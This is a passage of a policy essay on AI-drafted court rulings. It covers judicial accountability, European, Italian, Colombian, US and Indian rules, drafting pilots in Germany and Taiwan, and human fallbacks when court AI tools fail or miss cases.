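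Supporters also want one identifiable person to answer for each ruling. Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, adapted from 2025 guidelines by Judge Herbert Dixon and colleagues, says that judges "remain solely responsible for their decisions". If the order in the age discrimination case misquotes a deposition, the judge is responsible for the error even if a vendor's AI produced it.

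Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct* describes error-filled opinions by two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, who retracted them soon after critics pointed out the mistakes. Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Chuck Grassley then asked both judges to explain. According to Lawfare, they acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft the orders. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them.

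Two named people had to account for the errors here, so responsibility worked in that sense. But this happened only after the orders had gone out, and anyone with the record could have spotted the errors. This responsibility is also limited, because American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings and federal judges hold office for life. CEPEJ would have the state pay for harm caused by AI failures in court, however complex the system is. From the judge personally, a litigant mostly gets an explanation and a correction. These are worth having, but they don't show that the judge examined the draft before signing it.

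The third reason is that AI saves time. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who uploads case files to an AI tool, said it instantly builds a chronology that would take a clerk 30 minutes to an hour (Washington Post, quoted in Althouse, 2026). If a judge had 200 such cases a year, the tool would save clerks 100 to 200 hours, minus the time spent checking the chronologies. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, believes that generative AI can already draft a tentative ruling quickly and competently, and that courts under heavy pressure will probably find it irresistible.

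Faster drafting doesn't necessarily mean that cases are resolved sooner. A report on legal work from AI as Normal Technology points out that human decision-makers limit how much AI can speed up a case. Lawyers have the same tools as judges, and if AI lets them file more, judges will probably take longer to resolve disputes or hand more of the work to assistants, which lowers quality. A judge can work faster by reading less, but then it becomes harder to say that she made the decision. A court that promises both speed and human responsibility should therefore be able to say how many minutes its judges spend on each file.

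### Where the clerk comparison breaks down

The clerk comparison shows that a judge can adopt words she didn't write and still be the person who decided. It doesn't follow that she may trust a tool's draft as far as a clerk's, because she knows different things about the tool and the clerk.

A judge can gauge her clerk's reliability more easily than a language model's. She chooses him after an interview and a look at his writing, and then reads his memos every week. After a few months she may know that he is careful with facts but tends to miss procedural points, so she checks the procedure herself. A clerk who is out of his depth often writes a muddled memo or admits that he is unsure, whereas a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong. The clerk also remains the same person from month to month, while a vendor can replace the model behind a tool overnight.

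Many clerks are recent graduates who leave after a year or two, so a judge knows little about a new one when she assigns his first memo. In principle, a court could know far more about an AI tool, because it could test the tool on thousands of motions that judges have already decided, which nobody could do with a clerk. But somebody has to run the tests, publish the results, and repeat the tests after each update. Even then, the judge would know only the average error rate. She couldn't tell from a rate of 2% whether the draft on her desk is one of the bad ones, and she would need some other clue, such as an odd-looking citation, to know what to check.

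The judge can also question a clerk. Suppose the memo in the age discrimination case leaves out an appeals court decision about "fresh energy" remarks. The clerk might say he read it and thought the facts were too different, and she can then argue with him about the facts. Or he might say he never found it, which should make her wonder what else he missed. If she asks a language model the same question, it generates a plausible explanation that may have little to do with how it produced the draft. A good log of the tool's searches would show whether it retrieved the decision, but not why the draft gave the decision no weight. A clerk may also come to her office unasked and say that the outcome bothers him.

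In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Schlegel, a judge, compares an AI tool with his clerk. He gave a new case to a tool connected to real legal authorities and asked for a neutral bench memo. He instructed it in stages to verify the parties' citations, do its own research, summarise the record and build a timeline before drafting anything. These instructions supplied much of the method a judge would normally teach a clerk, yet he still preferred the clerk's work, as his title suggests. This is one judge's opinion of one case, and another tool or a weaker clerk might have reversed it. Still, it comes from someone who wanted the tool to work and wrote his instructions carefully.

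According to the guidelines that Texas Bar Practice published, a judge who gets information, analysis or advice from an AI tool, however good, risks relying on outside material that the parties have had no chance to answer. Clerks also have ideas the parties never hear, but a clerk works for the court under its confidentiality and conflict rules, and the judge can tell the clerk to stick to the record. The judge can give an AI tool the same instruction but can't be sure that nothing from its training has influenced the analysis.

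Staff used AI on the New Jersey and Mississippi orders, and the judges signed the results, so the comparison is also weak because it treats the clerk and the tool as alternatives. When a trusted clerk hands over a draft that AI wrote, the judge may read it as lightly as the clerk's own work. This may well be the more common danger, since several judges in the Northwestern survey didn't know what their clerks were doing with AI.

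None of this rules out AI assistance, but a judge should check a tool's draft more closely than a good clerk's, at least until she has comparable grounds for trusting the tool. The extra checking means she will save less time than a comparison of drafting speeds suggests. Whether judges catch the errors when they check is an empirical question.

### The Council of Europe guidelines

CEPEJ's guidelines of December 2025 are the fullest statement of the position. They are practical advice and don't bind states, but they set out protections for the judge's freedom in more detail than most court policies do. They guarantee a human judge, non-binding AI outputs and a right to opt out, and they provide that no judge has to use AI.

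The most original rule is that judges need not specifically justify a departure from what the AI recommends. Suppose a court did require a justification, and a judge with forty motions that week leans towards the employee when the tool recommends judgment for the employer. She could sign at once if she followed the tool, but ruling for the employee would mean writing an extra page to explain why, which might prompt questions from a supervisor. Over hundreds of cases, this extra work would push rulings towards the tool, even though its output wasn't binding. The rule's drawback is that judges don't have to provide these explanations, which would be good evidence of where the tool goes wrong. A court could invite judges to provide them voluntarily, and keep them from anyone who evaluates the judges.

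CEPEJ also advises against designing models to be as persuasive as possible. Parties have a right to know which elements of a ruling AI helped to produce, a much broader disclosure duty than the one in Los Angeles. Courts should keep "the capacity to return to previous systems" if generative AI doesn't objectively improve their services. This provision addresses poor performance more than sudden outages.

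Some passages are hard to reconcile. The guidelines forbid delegating legal reasoning and the assessment of evidence to AI, yet in highly standardised procedures they contemplate AI that proposes drafts incorporating the relevant case law. Such a draft contains legal reasoning, so the ban makes sense only if "delegating" means accepting the reasoning without one's own analysis. The guidelines also say that procedural law should determine in advance when courts use AI, so that judges needn't activate it themselves. A tool that starts by default could weaken the right to opt out, since the judge may see its suggestion before she can decline it. CEPEJ also wants courts to use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making, which, taken literally, would exclude the large language models that the rest of the document is about.

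The guidelines are firmest on constitutional questions. They argue that today's AI lacks the capacity for the value judgements these questions require, but that even a capable system should leave such judgements to people, because they concern how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. Elsewhere the guidelines rely more on current limitations, such as hallucination, and would need new arguments if those limitations disappeared.

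### European Union law

*Annex III* of the EU's AI Act lists uses that are regulated as high-risk, including AI that helps a court to research or interpret the facts and the law, or to apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, but *Recital 61* limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties, as an arbitral award does. The same recital includes a line that supporters of human decisions like to quote: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

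Recitals aren't binding, so the closest thing to a duty is Article 14, on human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Because the article covers what an overseer is able to do, a tool that lets a judge reject any draft would comply even if the judge never rejected one.

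A drafting tool stays in the high-risk category even when a human signs the ruling. In its examples in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission classes a system that drafts judgments, or only their reasoning, as high-risk. It does the same for a system that drafts small-claims decisions from templates, because that system is so close to the decision. A tool that builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it falls outside the category. The Act, reproduced in part in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, makes exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and for improving work that a person has already completed. The Commission applies the second exception to tools that proofread a judge's own draft, or that compare her finished draft with the file and list factual points she may have missed.

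That last example is useful because the tool helps a judge after she has reasoned her way to a result, and the lighter regulation gives vendors some reason to build it. It would have caught a missing "fresh energy" remark without suggesting who should win. The Commission is less convincing on timelines. Selecting events for a chronology involves judging their relevance, even when software does it, as the Quebec courts recognised when they limited timelines to facts the judge had identified.

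These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Until then, European courts that buy drafting tools have to rely on national law, data protection law and their own policies.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If software dismissed the age discrimination claim and no judge looked at it, the woman could invoke Article 22, unless a statute authorised the process with suitable safeguards. If a judge signed the same text, the employer's lawyers would argue that the decision was no longer solely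 automated. European data protection authorities say that token involvement isn't enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a machine draft that a judge adopts without scrutiny might count too, but no such ruling is known. The woman would struggle to prove that the judge had done this, since she can't see how long the judge spent on the case. Data protection authorities also have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so she would have to persuade another court.

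### Italy, Colombia, Virginia and New York

National rules agree that people decide, but they differ in how much of the deciding they reserve.

When courts use AI, Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves for the magistrate every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to evaluate facts and evidence, and how to rule. A judge would arguably break this law if she let software weigh the depositions, even if she then chose the outcome herself. Under the law, the justice ministry also authorises the use of AI in the ordinary courts until the EU's AI Act is fully in effect, which will now be later than the legislators expected.

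In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling about an autistic child whose family sought relief from fees for his treatment. The appeal judge had ruled for the child. He had also asked ChatGPT several questions and included its answers in his decision. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had given legal grounds for his decision before using the tool. It held that AI can't replace a judge in reasoning or deciding, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to produce guidelines. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the resulting guidelines require judges and staff to disclose whether they used AI in a decision, which tool, and how. The due process finding depended on the order of work, which the Quebec checklist also covers. The judgment leaves open how the court would have ruled if the judge had used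 ChatGPT first.

Virginia's short 2025 statute covers only criminal justice decisions, from pre-trial detention to parole. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judicial officer, or whoever else has the task, to make each decision, and allows none "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants may challenge an AI recommendation in any way the law already permits. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the bill, told WVTF for *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that he wanted to prevent over-reliance on these tools. The version that passed the House would have done more to prevent this. According to the Virginia Public Access Project's summary (2025), it provided that an AI recommendation "shall not be the sole basis" for a decision. The bill as introduced in the Virginia General Assembly also defined human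 oversight as a process in which a qualified person reviews and approves the output.

Neither provision survived. The difference matters when a judge detains a defendant solely because of a high risk score. She would have violated the House version, but she appears to comply with the enacted text because she is the judicial officer, she made the decision, and a human was involved. A defence lawyer could argue that copying a score isn't "making" a decision, but would have only that verb to rely on.

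The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) sets out an interim policy for all judges and staff in the state courts. Judges may not delegate decision-making "to any other person or entity", which covers both clerks and software. Since New York judges may use clerks' drafts, the policy implies that they may also use AI drafts, as long as they make the decision themselves. But it also warns that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal research and legal writing, and most of the approved products in October 2025 were general-purpose, including Microsoft's Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT. Under the policy, judges could therefore use AI but had few approved products suitable for drafting a ruling. The policy requires training before anyone uses generative AI and review of whatever it produces, but it doesn't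 require judges to tell the parties they used it.

### Drafting systems in Germany and Taiwan

*AI shouldn't be used to decide even 'simple' court cases* (2026), a Conversation article that News Arena India republished, describes Frauke, a system that Frankfurt's district court tested on air passengers' claims. Frauke shows how AI assistance with a human final decision can work in a narrow field. The claims suit standardisation because EU law sets fixed compensation for long delays, so most disputes depend on the length of the delay, the distance, and whether something outside the airline's control caused it.

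Frauke analyses earlier cases and rulings and prepares passages of judgment text. The judge rules on the claim, then assembles the written judgment from those passages. A passenger whose flight arrived four hours late because of a technical fault would therefore get a judge's decision in wording the court has used many times before. Ruling first removes much of the worry about anchoring, as long as judges follow that order. Some worry remains because an unusual argument has no ready-made passage. Judges have a small incentive to treat such a case as familiar, because they could then finish the judgment in minutes instead of writing it from scratch.

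One of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles Frauke, is a system that groups similar claims by their facts, searches for matching decisions and suggests text for the new judgment. The Commission treats the combination as high-risk, although grouping claims alone could qualify for an exemption. This is sensible because the grouping determines which passages the judge sees.

Taiwan's pilot went further. According to the same article, its tool drafts complete rulings, including the facts, legal reasoning, citations and verdict, for cases of drink-driving and of aiding and abetting fraud. A judge reviews the draft and can issue it as the official judgment, with or without changes. The judge therefore sees a proposed verdict in a criminal case before writing anything. CEPEJ's guidelines, which don't apply in Taiwan, would limit AI to technical support wherever a person could lose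 their liberty. Yet both the Taiwanese tool and Frauke would satisfy a law that requires only a human final decision. The article's author opposes handing even simple cases to AI, and warns that paying for continuous oversight and correction may cancel out the savings.

### What Estonia automated

People in this debate often cite Estonia as the country that built a robot judge. The story comes from a Wired article of March 2019, which the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated. According to that account, the justice ministry officially asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design a system for small-claims disputes.

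In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and said that the public sector had never had an AI judge project "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps and reduce the courts' workload. *Robot judge*, by the Estonian law firm Ellex, also reports that no AI judges are in use in the country.

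The system that does exist is more modest. The Blavatnik School of Government (2026) describes a semi-automated procedure for civil claims of up to €8,000, in which a computer generates orders from the information the parties supply and issues them automatically. The Conversation article gives the limit as €7,000 and adds that human clerks oversee the process. The procedure handles demands for payment, and if the debtor objects, the claim moves to ordinary proceedings. It doesn't involve weighing evidence or choosing between two versions of events, so it needs no generative AI.

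If the Blavatnik description is right, a debtor who never responds can receive an enforceable order without any judge having considered the debt. That is close to the arrangement in which judges step in only on request, and it would be hard to reconcile with a strict rule that a person must decide every case. Supporters of such a rule could argue that undisputed debts should be exempt because they leave a judge nothing to decide. They would then have to explain how a court can tell a debtor who accepts the claim from one who never opened the letter.

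## The case for keeping a human fallback

Even if judges make every final decision, a court may be unable to keep working when its software stops. If Frauke, the Frankfurt drafting system, went down, judges would have to write each judgment on passengers' claims from scratch while new claims kept arriving. Supporters of a human fallback want courts to prepare for such a failure.

### From a duty to decide to a duty to prepare

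The argument is that courts must keep deciding cases and every tool sometimes fails, so someone must be able to decide cases without the tool.

California's rules on court closures illustrate the first premise. When the Los Angeles court wanted to close for one Monday in July 2024, its presiding judge had to ask the state's chief justice for an emergency order. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County (2024) then issued a general order that extended a series of legal deadlines by a day, including those for bringing an arrested person before a magistrate, starting a criminal trial and releasing a child from custody. It also extended temporary restraining orders that would have expired that Monday. Courts close for holidays, and civil cases often wait for months, so the premise is only that some decisions can't wait and that a court may not put off the rest for ever.

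Few people would dispute the second premise. The conclusion is the weak point, because a court could keep a second AI tool from another vendor instead of people. That tool would cover the loss of one model and many outages, but it wouldn't help if a cyberattack forced the court to disconnect everything. Two tools that read the same incomplete file may miss the same fact, and models trained on much the same text may share an error. Somebody also has to notice that the first tool has failed before the court can switch. A second tool therefore reduces how often people have to step in, and perhaps how many the court must keep ready, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

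The need for a human fallback is not a reason to ban AI from ordinary cases. After a cyberattack shut down its electronic systems in 2023, the Kansas judiciary restored them and asked legislators to fund cybersecurity posts rather than going back to paper permanently. Similarly, judges who can research a motion by hand don't have to do it every time. The need for a fallback would support a ban only if any use of AI made people lose the skill, and regular practice on some cases seems a more proportionate remedy.

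It is harder to say how large the capacity must be. Abou-Diwan's *After ransomware attack, LA Superior Court is nowhere near back to business* reports that Los Angeles judges had an average of 847 cases each in December 2023. In Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, D. Y. Chandrachud, a former chief justice of India, said that an Indian district judge handles about 2,200. If a court used AI to take on twice as many cases with the same staff, it could not decide them all without it. It would have to choose which to hear first, and the age discrimination claim would have to wait. The Los Angeles order is a reasonable start on that list because it deals mostly with people in custody, children and people who need protection.

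### When the output is wrong

A fallback is most obviously needed when a tool runs normally but produces wrong or corrupted output. In Andhra Pradesh, India, a trial judge based a decision on four invented Supreme Court precedents. The Supreme Court called this misconduct, in a case that Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* identifies as *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*. For a single bad ruling, the fallback is ordinary legal research by someone who knows how to do it.

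Errors in a shared model are a bigger problem than errors by individual clerks. Suppose a court decides 300 summary judgment motions a year in discrimination cases, and its law clerks misstate the legal test 2% of the time. That makes about six mistakes, scattered across different chambers, and another judge may well notice one of them. If every chambers instead used the same model, and it made an error about how much evidence an employee needs to reach a jury, all 300 drafts could contain the same mistake in the employer's favour. Comparing the drafts would not expose the mistake, because they would all contain it.

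After finding the error, the court would have to switch the tool off and decide new motions without it while also rechecking the old ones. This kind of failure can therefore require more human work than an outage of the same length. The court may also not know how far back to check. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) points out that companies update commercial models frequently, often without public notice, so a system may change several times within months of its approval. If the court had recorded which version produced each draft, it could find the affected rulings. Otherwise it would have to recheck everything since the tool last passed a test.

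Some shared tools process evidence before any judge sees it. Chandrachud reported that all trial courts in Kerala have used speech-to-text software to record witness testimony since November 2025. If such software regularly dropped a negative in one dialect, "I did not see him" would enter the record as "I did see him". The trial judge, the appeal court and any AI tool that summarised the transcript would all work from the same error. Skilled people could correct the record only if the court had kept the audio or someone who was in the room remembered the answer. A fallback therefore needs both the original material and staff who can use it.

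Translation carries a similar risk on a larger scale. India's Supreme Court has published more than 83,000 translations of judgments in 18 languages with the help of an AI tool, SUVAS, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). A single mistranslated legal term could recur in thousands of them. Chandrachud says people vet the translations, and he wants a person to check every machine translation.

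### When the tool is unavailable

A court can also lose a tool altogether. Two recent cyberattacks show how courts cope when their computers fail, although neither was a failure of AI. Both disabled filing systems and case records, and the one in Los Angeles also disabled the telephones.

Luckert's *State of the Judiciary* (2024), her address to legislators as chief justice of Kansas, described the earlier attack. Affiliates of a Russian-based ransomware group entered the judiciary's systems before dawn on 12 October 2023. Ransomware locks an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment for releasing them. Technical staff cut off outside access to the systems to stop the damage spreading, which shut down electronic services across the state. Lawyers could no longer file electronically, and district courts lost their case-processing system. The online portal for protection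 orders also went down, according to the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Supreme Court says state courts will stay open* (2023).

The courts stayed open and accepted documents on paper and, in some cases, by fax. Some lawyers had never filed on paper, so the judiciary directed them to forms and instructions. The state's highest court also had to change the rules during the outage. *Unavailability of Electronic Filing Systems Continues* (Kansas Supreme Court, 2023) declared almost every clerk's office legally "inaccessible" and allowed parties who had missed a deadline because of the outage to ask for relief. A further order, announced in *Supreme Court adopts temporary rule* (Kansas Judicial Branch, 2023), let parties deliver court papers to each other by email.

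The judiciary refused to pay a ransom and had working backups, but recovery was slow. According to the Kansas Judicial Branch, electronic filing returned to district courts statewide on 19 January 2024, 14 weeks after the attack. Paper had kept the courts open, but much of the work had been postponed. Staff then had to work through the paper that had piled up, as the branch describes in *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog*.

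Johnson County, the most populous in Kansas, was the one county that escaped, because it had not yet moved to the state's new system and still ran its own, according to the law firm Duane Morris. This was luck, but it suggests that courts with different systems are less likely to fail together. The same would apply to AI tools, although a shared tool is cheaper to buy and easier to test.

Los Angeles County's court detected a ransomware attack on Friday 19 July 2024 and shut down nearly all its network systems. Officials said the attack did not appear to be related to the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled Windows computers worldwide that week, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The court closed all 36 courthouses on Monday and reopened them on Tuesday, but Daily Journal's *LA County courts to reopen today following ransomware attack* (2024) reported that the court expected delays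 and that remote hearings would remain offline.

The court gave two reasons for closing. In its press release, it said that another day would let the technical team concentrate on restoring the systems. In the order, signed by Samantha Jessner, then the presiding judge and now one of the judges testing Learned Hand, the court said that obstacles made it "impossible" to conduct proceedings on Monday. These reasons are compatible, but if hearings really were impossible, the largest trial court in the country had no usable fallback that day. If they were only difficult, the court may have decided that closing for a day was better than working badly.

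Either way, some of the burden fell on people under arrest. The LA County Public Defender's Office (2024) kept its offices open and its lawyers available, since the attack had not affected its systems. But the court could now lawfully make a client who was due to see a magistrate by Monday wait until Tuesday.

These attacks show how much courts improvise and how long recovery can take. They are weaker evidence about AI failures, because the judges lost their files but not their ability to analyse a case. When an AI tool fails, the files may still be accessible while the research and drafts are missing. A judge who has never worked without the tool might find this harder than a switch to paper. The files may also be unavailable during an AI outage, since one attack could take down both.

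Vendors can take a tool away too. The Los Angeles pilot depends on five companies: Learned Hand, Clio (which is buying Learned Hand), and the three developers whose models the tool uses. Any of the developers could retire a model or suspend access to it, and Learned Hand or Clio could change or drop the product. The tool may survive the loss of one model, but its drafts might change, so the court would need to test it again.

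A vendor retiring a tool is less disruptive at first than an attack, because the vendor will usually give notice and the court's other systems keep working, but the loss is permanent. The Los Angeles pilot will last about a year, and a court that takes that long to evaluate a tool could not responsibly replace it in a week. Until the court approved a replacement, its judges and research attorneys would have to do the work themselves.

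### When the tool misses a case

A tool can also work as designed and still be unsuitable for a case, because the law may have changed. If an appeals court ruled on Tuesday that a remark like "fresh energy" is enough to send an age discrimination claim to a jury, and the vendor updated its database every weekend, a draft produced on Thursday would apply the old law. Each citation would be genuine, and a check against the database would find nothing wrong.

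The tool may also never receive an important fact. At the hearing, the woman's lawyer might hand the judge a text message that nobody had uploaded. Or a tool may have no category for an unusual claim. Suppose a system sorts flight claims by the length of the delay, the distance and the cause, and a passenger says that the airline persuaded her to give up her claim in exchange for a voucher. The system could calculate her compensation correctly without addressing the real question of whether she is still entitled to it.

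Indian courts may face this problem when they decide which cases to hear first. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate interviewed by Supreme Court Observer, supports using AI to list cases because he thinks it could make the process more transparent and uniform. But he warns that such a tool would rely only on the parties' written claims, which lawyers often slant in their clients' favour. Bad drafting could also distort the claims. If a petition challenging a man's detention began with two pages about missing prison records, a listing tool might treat it as a routine dispute about records, and he would stay in custody while the petition waited to be heard.

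This is a foreseen risk rather than a recorded failure, and Dwivedi himself sees no great danger in AI listing. A human clerk who read only the first two pages might make the same mistake, but the man's lawyer can go to the clerk or a judge and explain the urgency. A reserve of judges for outages would not help this man if his lawyer had nobody to approach on an ordinary day.

### India's draft regulations

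India's proposed rules contain an unusually explicit fallback duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) published draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts*, written under its AI Committee, that would cover every court in the country, as well as tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases.

Regulation 4, on human primacy, makes AI subservient to human judgment and gives judicial officers exclusive authority to determine law and fact. This goes further than requiring a human signature, because judicial officers must make both the final decision and the findings that lead to it.

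Regulation 8 makes the officer who uses AI solely accountable for the result. A judge can't excuse a plainly wrong ruling by blaming a hallucination or an opaque system. AI output is only advisory, and users must take reasonable care to verify it. But the responsible officer may skip verification, and not only in administrative work, if he records his reasons in writing. An AI Secretariat would run the system day to day in each High Court. It can certify a tool used only in administration as reliable, and then nobody has to verify the tool's individual outputs.

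Both exceptions make a fallback less likely to start when it should, since a court that doesn't check outputs is slow to discover errors. The second exception especially raises the risk of missed cases. The draft classifies the listing of cases as administrative, so the Secretariat could exempt a listing tool from checks on each output. The detained man's petition could then end up at the bottom of the list without anyone having looked at it.

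Regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption and requires courts to actively look for ways to use AI. An authority that restricts a tool has to give written reasons and go no further than the problem requires. Regulation 17 adds that, other things being equal, courts should prefer adoption to restraint. If a High Court wanted to keep a tenth of its research free of AI so that staff stayed in practice, it could probably justify this, but it would have to make the case, whereas the presumption would favour a court that adopted AI everywhere. The draft would be more balanced if it named preserving the ability to work without AI as a valid reason for restriction.

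The prohibitions in regulation 20 are described as absolute. No court may reach an outcome through an algorithm alone, and nobody may use AI to score a person's risk of absconding or reoffending, or to judge a witness's credibility. AI may not decide cases or sentence people without human involvement, and a judge must evaluate its output independently. Because no authority can relax these rules, the power to skip verification should not excuse a judge from that evaluation. The regulation also bans unexplainable systems wherever they could materially affect a person's rights or liberty. Taken literally, this ban could exclude many large language models from legal research, although regulation 19 permits AI research and summaries. If a High Court enforced that reading after its judges had come to rely on such a tool, the court would need its human fallback immediately.

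Regulation 42 requires every High Court to maintain an emergency protocol for the failure, malfunction or unavailability of any AI tool. The protocol must keep essential court processes going by "manual or alternative means", and the court must test it periodically. When a tool fails or a court suspends it, the AI Secretariat activates the protocol and notifies the High Court's judge-led AI Committee within 24 hours.

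Regulation 42 is more concrete than CEPEJ's advice that courts keep the capacity to return to earlier systems, because it assigns the job to a particular office and requires tests, but it has several gaps. The duty falls on High Courts, so nobody is expressly required to write a protocol for the Supreme Court. The draft doesn't define "essential". "Alternative means" could include a second AI tool, so a court might comply without keeping anyone able to do the work by hand. The Secretariat decides how often to test the protocol, while audits of AI systems must take place at least once a year. A chief justice could also relax regulation 42 for a particular court or tool, since that power excludes only the prohibitions in regulation 20.

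The training rules don't fill these gaps. The compulsory topics include the limits of AI systems, their biases and errors, data protection, and how to report incidents, but not how to work without the systems, so a High Court could meet every training requirement and still have staff who had never prepared a case by hand.

The draft also does little about vendors who withdraw their products. It lists the terms every AI contract must contain, from data ownership to liability for harm, but does not require notice before a vendor retires a model or a period of continued service afterwards. Courts would own tools developed with their data or resources, or hold a permanent licence to them. That helps if the court can run the software itself, but not if the software needs a model on someone else's servers. Replacing the model could be slow, because each new system needs a technical and ethical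 assessment before approval. The expedited 30-day approval covers only administrative tools that don't involve parties' personal data.

The Supreme Court's draft AI regulations are not yet law. The court extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July 2026. The association of lawyers entitled to file cases there urged caution in deploying AI, as LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported. On 1 October the chief justice, Surya Kant, still called the regulations a draft, and no revised text appears to have been published. Before they become final, Chandrachud wants them to include a way for litigants to challenge AI errors, training for district judges and independent audits. The current text requires courts to conduct their audits in-house.

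The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026) notes that if the rules are adopted, each High Court's chief justice would choose when they take effect there, and could set different dates for different provisions. A High Court could therefore bring in the presumption for AI first and the fallback protocol years later. It would be safer to make the protocol a condition of using any tool the court would struggle to work without.

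### Who can start a fallback

The Indian draft divides the relevant powers among several people.

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Decide law and fact, treating AI output as advisory | No express power to start the court-wide protocol |
| Officer supervising a tool | Accept, change or reject its output; must report malfunctions that could have legal consequences | Must rely on the Secretariat to start the protocol |
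| AI Secretariat | Start the protocol when a tool fails or a court suspends it | No stated power to start it for a single missed case |
| AI Committee | Suspend a system after an enquiry into a prohibited use | Meets at least every three months, or more often if needed |
| Litigant | Apply to the court over harm from a prohibited use | No guaranteed procedure for errors in permitted uses |

It makes sense for one office to control the court-wide switch, because hundreds of judges can't each decide whether the filing system has gone over to paper. But going back to human work in a single case shouldn't depend on that office. A judge who thinks an AI draft has missed the point should be able to set it aside and have the work done by hand without asking anyone first. The draft rules probably allow this, since the judge has final authority over law and fact. But she may not have the staff time,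 because the protocol that would release it applies only when a tool fails or a court suspends it.

Litigants are in a weaker position. The guaranteed complaints procedure does not cover permitted uses such as translation, so a woman whose testimony was mistranslated could not use it. The High Court may create a broader procedure, and she would keep whatever remedies other laws give her. She would also have to know that a machine had translated her words. The draft requires courts to tell parties when AI materially assists with managing a case or analysing documents, and a separate clause requires any AI use by the court to be declared. If courts follow that clause, litigants could look for errors that nobody inside the court would recognise.

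If parties had an unlimited right to demand that a person do the work, those who expected to lose could use it to cause delay. Under a fairer rule, the party would have to identify something specific that the tool got wrong or never considered, such as an appeal ruling issued the day before or a text message. A person would then have to review the objection, because the same tool could miss the problem again. People without lawyers would need more help, since they may not know which omissions matter.

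### How anyone notices a missed case

Detecting an outage takes no special procedure, and some wrong outputs are also easy to find. Chandrachud estimates that a non-existent citation takes 30 seconds to catch, whereas a genuine judgment with an invented paragraph will pass every casual check. A missed case can be harder still to catch, because the draft may contain nothing false. The judge would have to notice the omission, which usually means reading the file or listening to the parties.

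Appeals help only those who bring them. The parties to a case have the strongest reason to raise a problem, but some will never notice it, and the side that benefits from it may keep quiet.

A court could look for missed cases by having judges decide a random sample without AI and comparing the results. Suppose a tool misses 50 cases out of 10,000, and judges decide 500 of the 10,000. Even if they recognise every missed case in the sample, they will find two or three of the 50 on average, and there is about an 8% chance that they will find none. Sampling can therefore reveal a pattern, such as repeated trouble with airline vouchers, but it won't find most of the people affected. To find them, the court would have to search its past cases for the same feature.

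The draft's incident database could help with that search. Each Secretariat would record the errors it learned of and share its findings with the other High Courts, so a problem noticed in Kerala could prompt a check in Gujarat. But a case enters the database only after somebody notices the error. A court that adopts AI listing could rely less on luck by having a person skim every petition from someone in custody that the tool ranks as routine. This would take a few minutes per petition and give the detained man a chance of being noticed even if his lawyer had buried the important fact on page three.

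## The case against requiring human-only rulings

Unlike a human fallback, a requirement for AI-free rulings would stop courts from using AI for rulings even when it works normally. Opponents argue that nobody could define such a requirement clearly or enforce it, and that it would make litigants wait longer. Most of these opponents still want a person to make the final decision. A smaller group would let AI decide some disputes, and they must also answer the objections about delegation and equal standing.

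### What would count as using AI

Suppose a legislature forbids judges to use AI in reaching or writing a decision. The judge in the age discrimination case searches a legal database for rulings on remarks like "fresh energy". The database ranks the results with machine learning and shows an AI-generated summary above the first case. Her word processor then suggests how to finish her sentences. If the ban covers all these features, she can hardly work at a computer, but if it covers none of them, a vendor could get around it by building a drafting tool into the word processor and calling it an editing feature.

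The American federal judiciary has run into this problem while writing rules for evidence. Its proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the reliability standards for expert testimony, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers but left "machine-generated" undefined, as National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out. The American Association for Justice objected that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Many commenters thought the exemption was vague too, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions".

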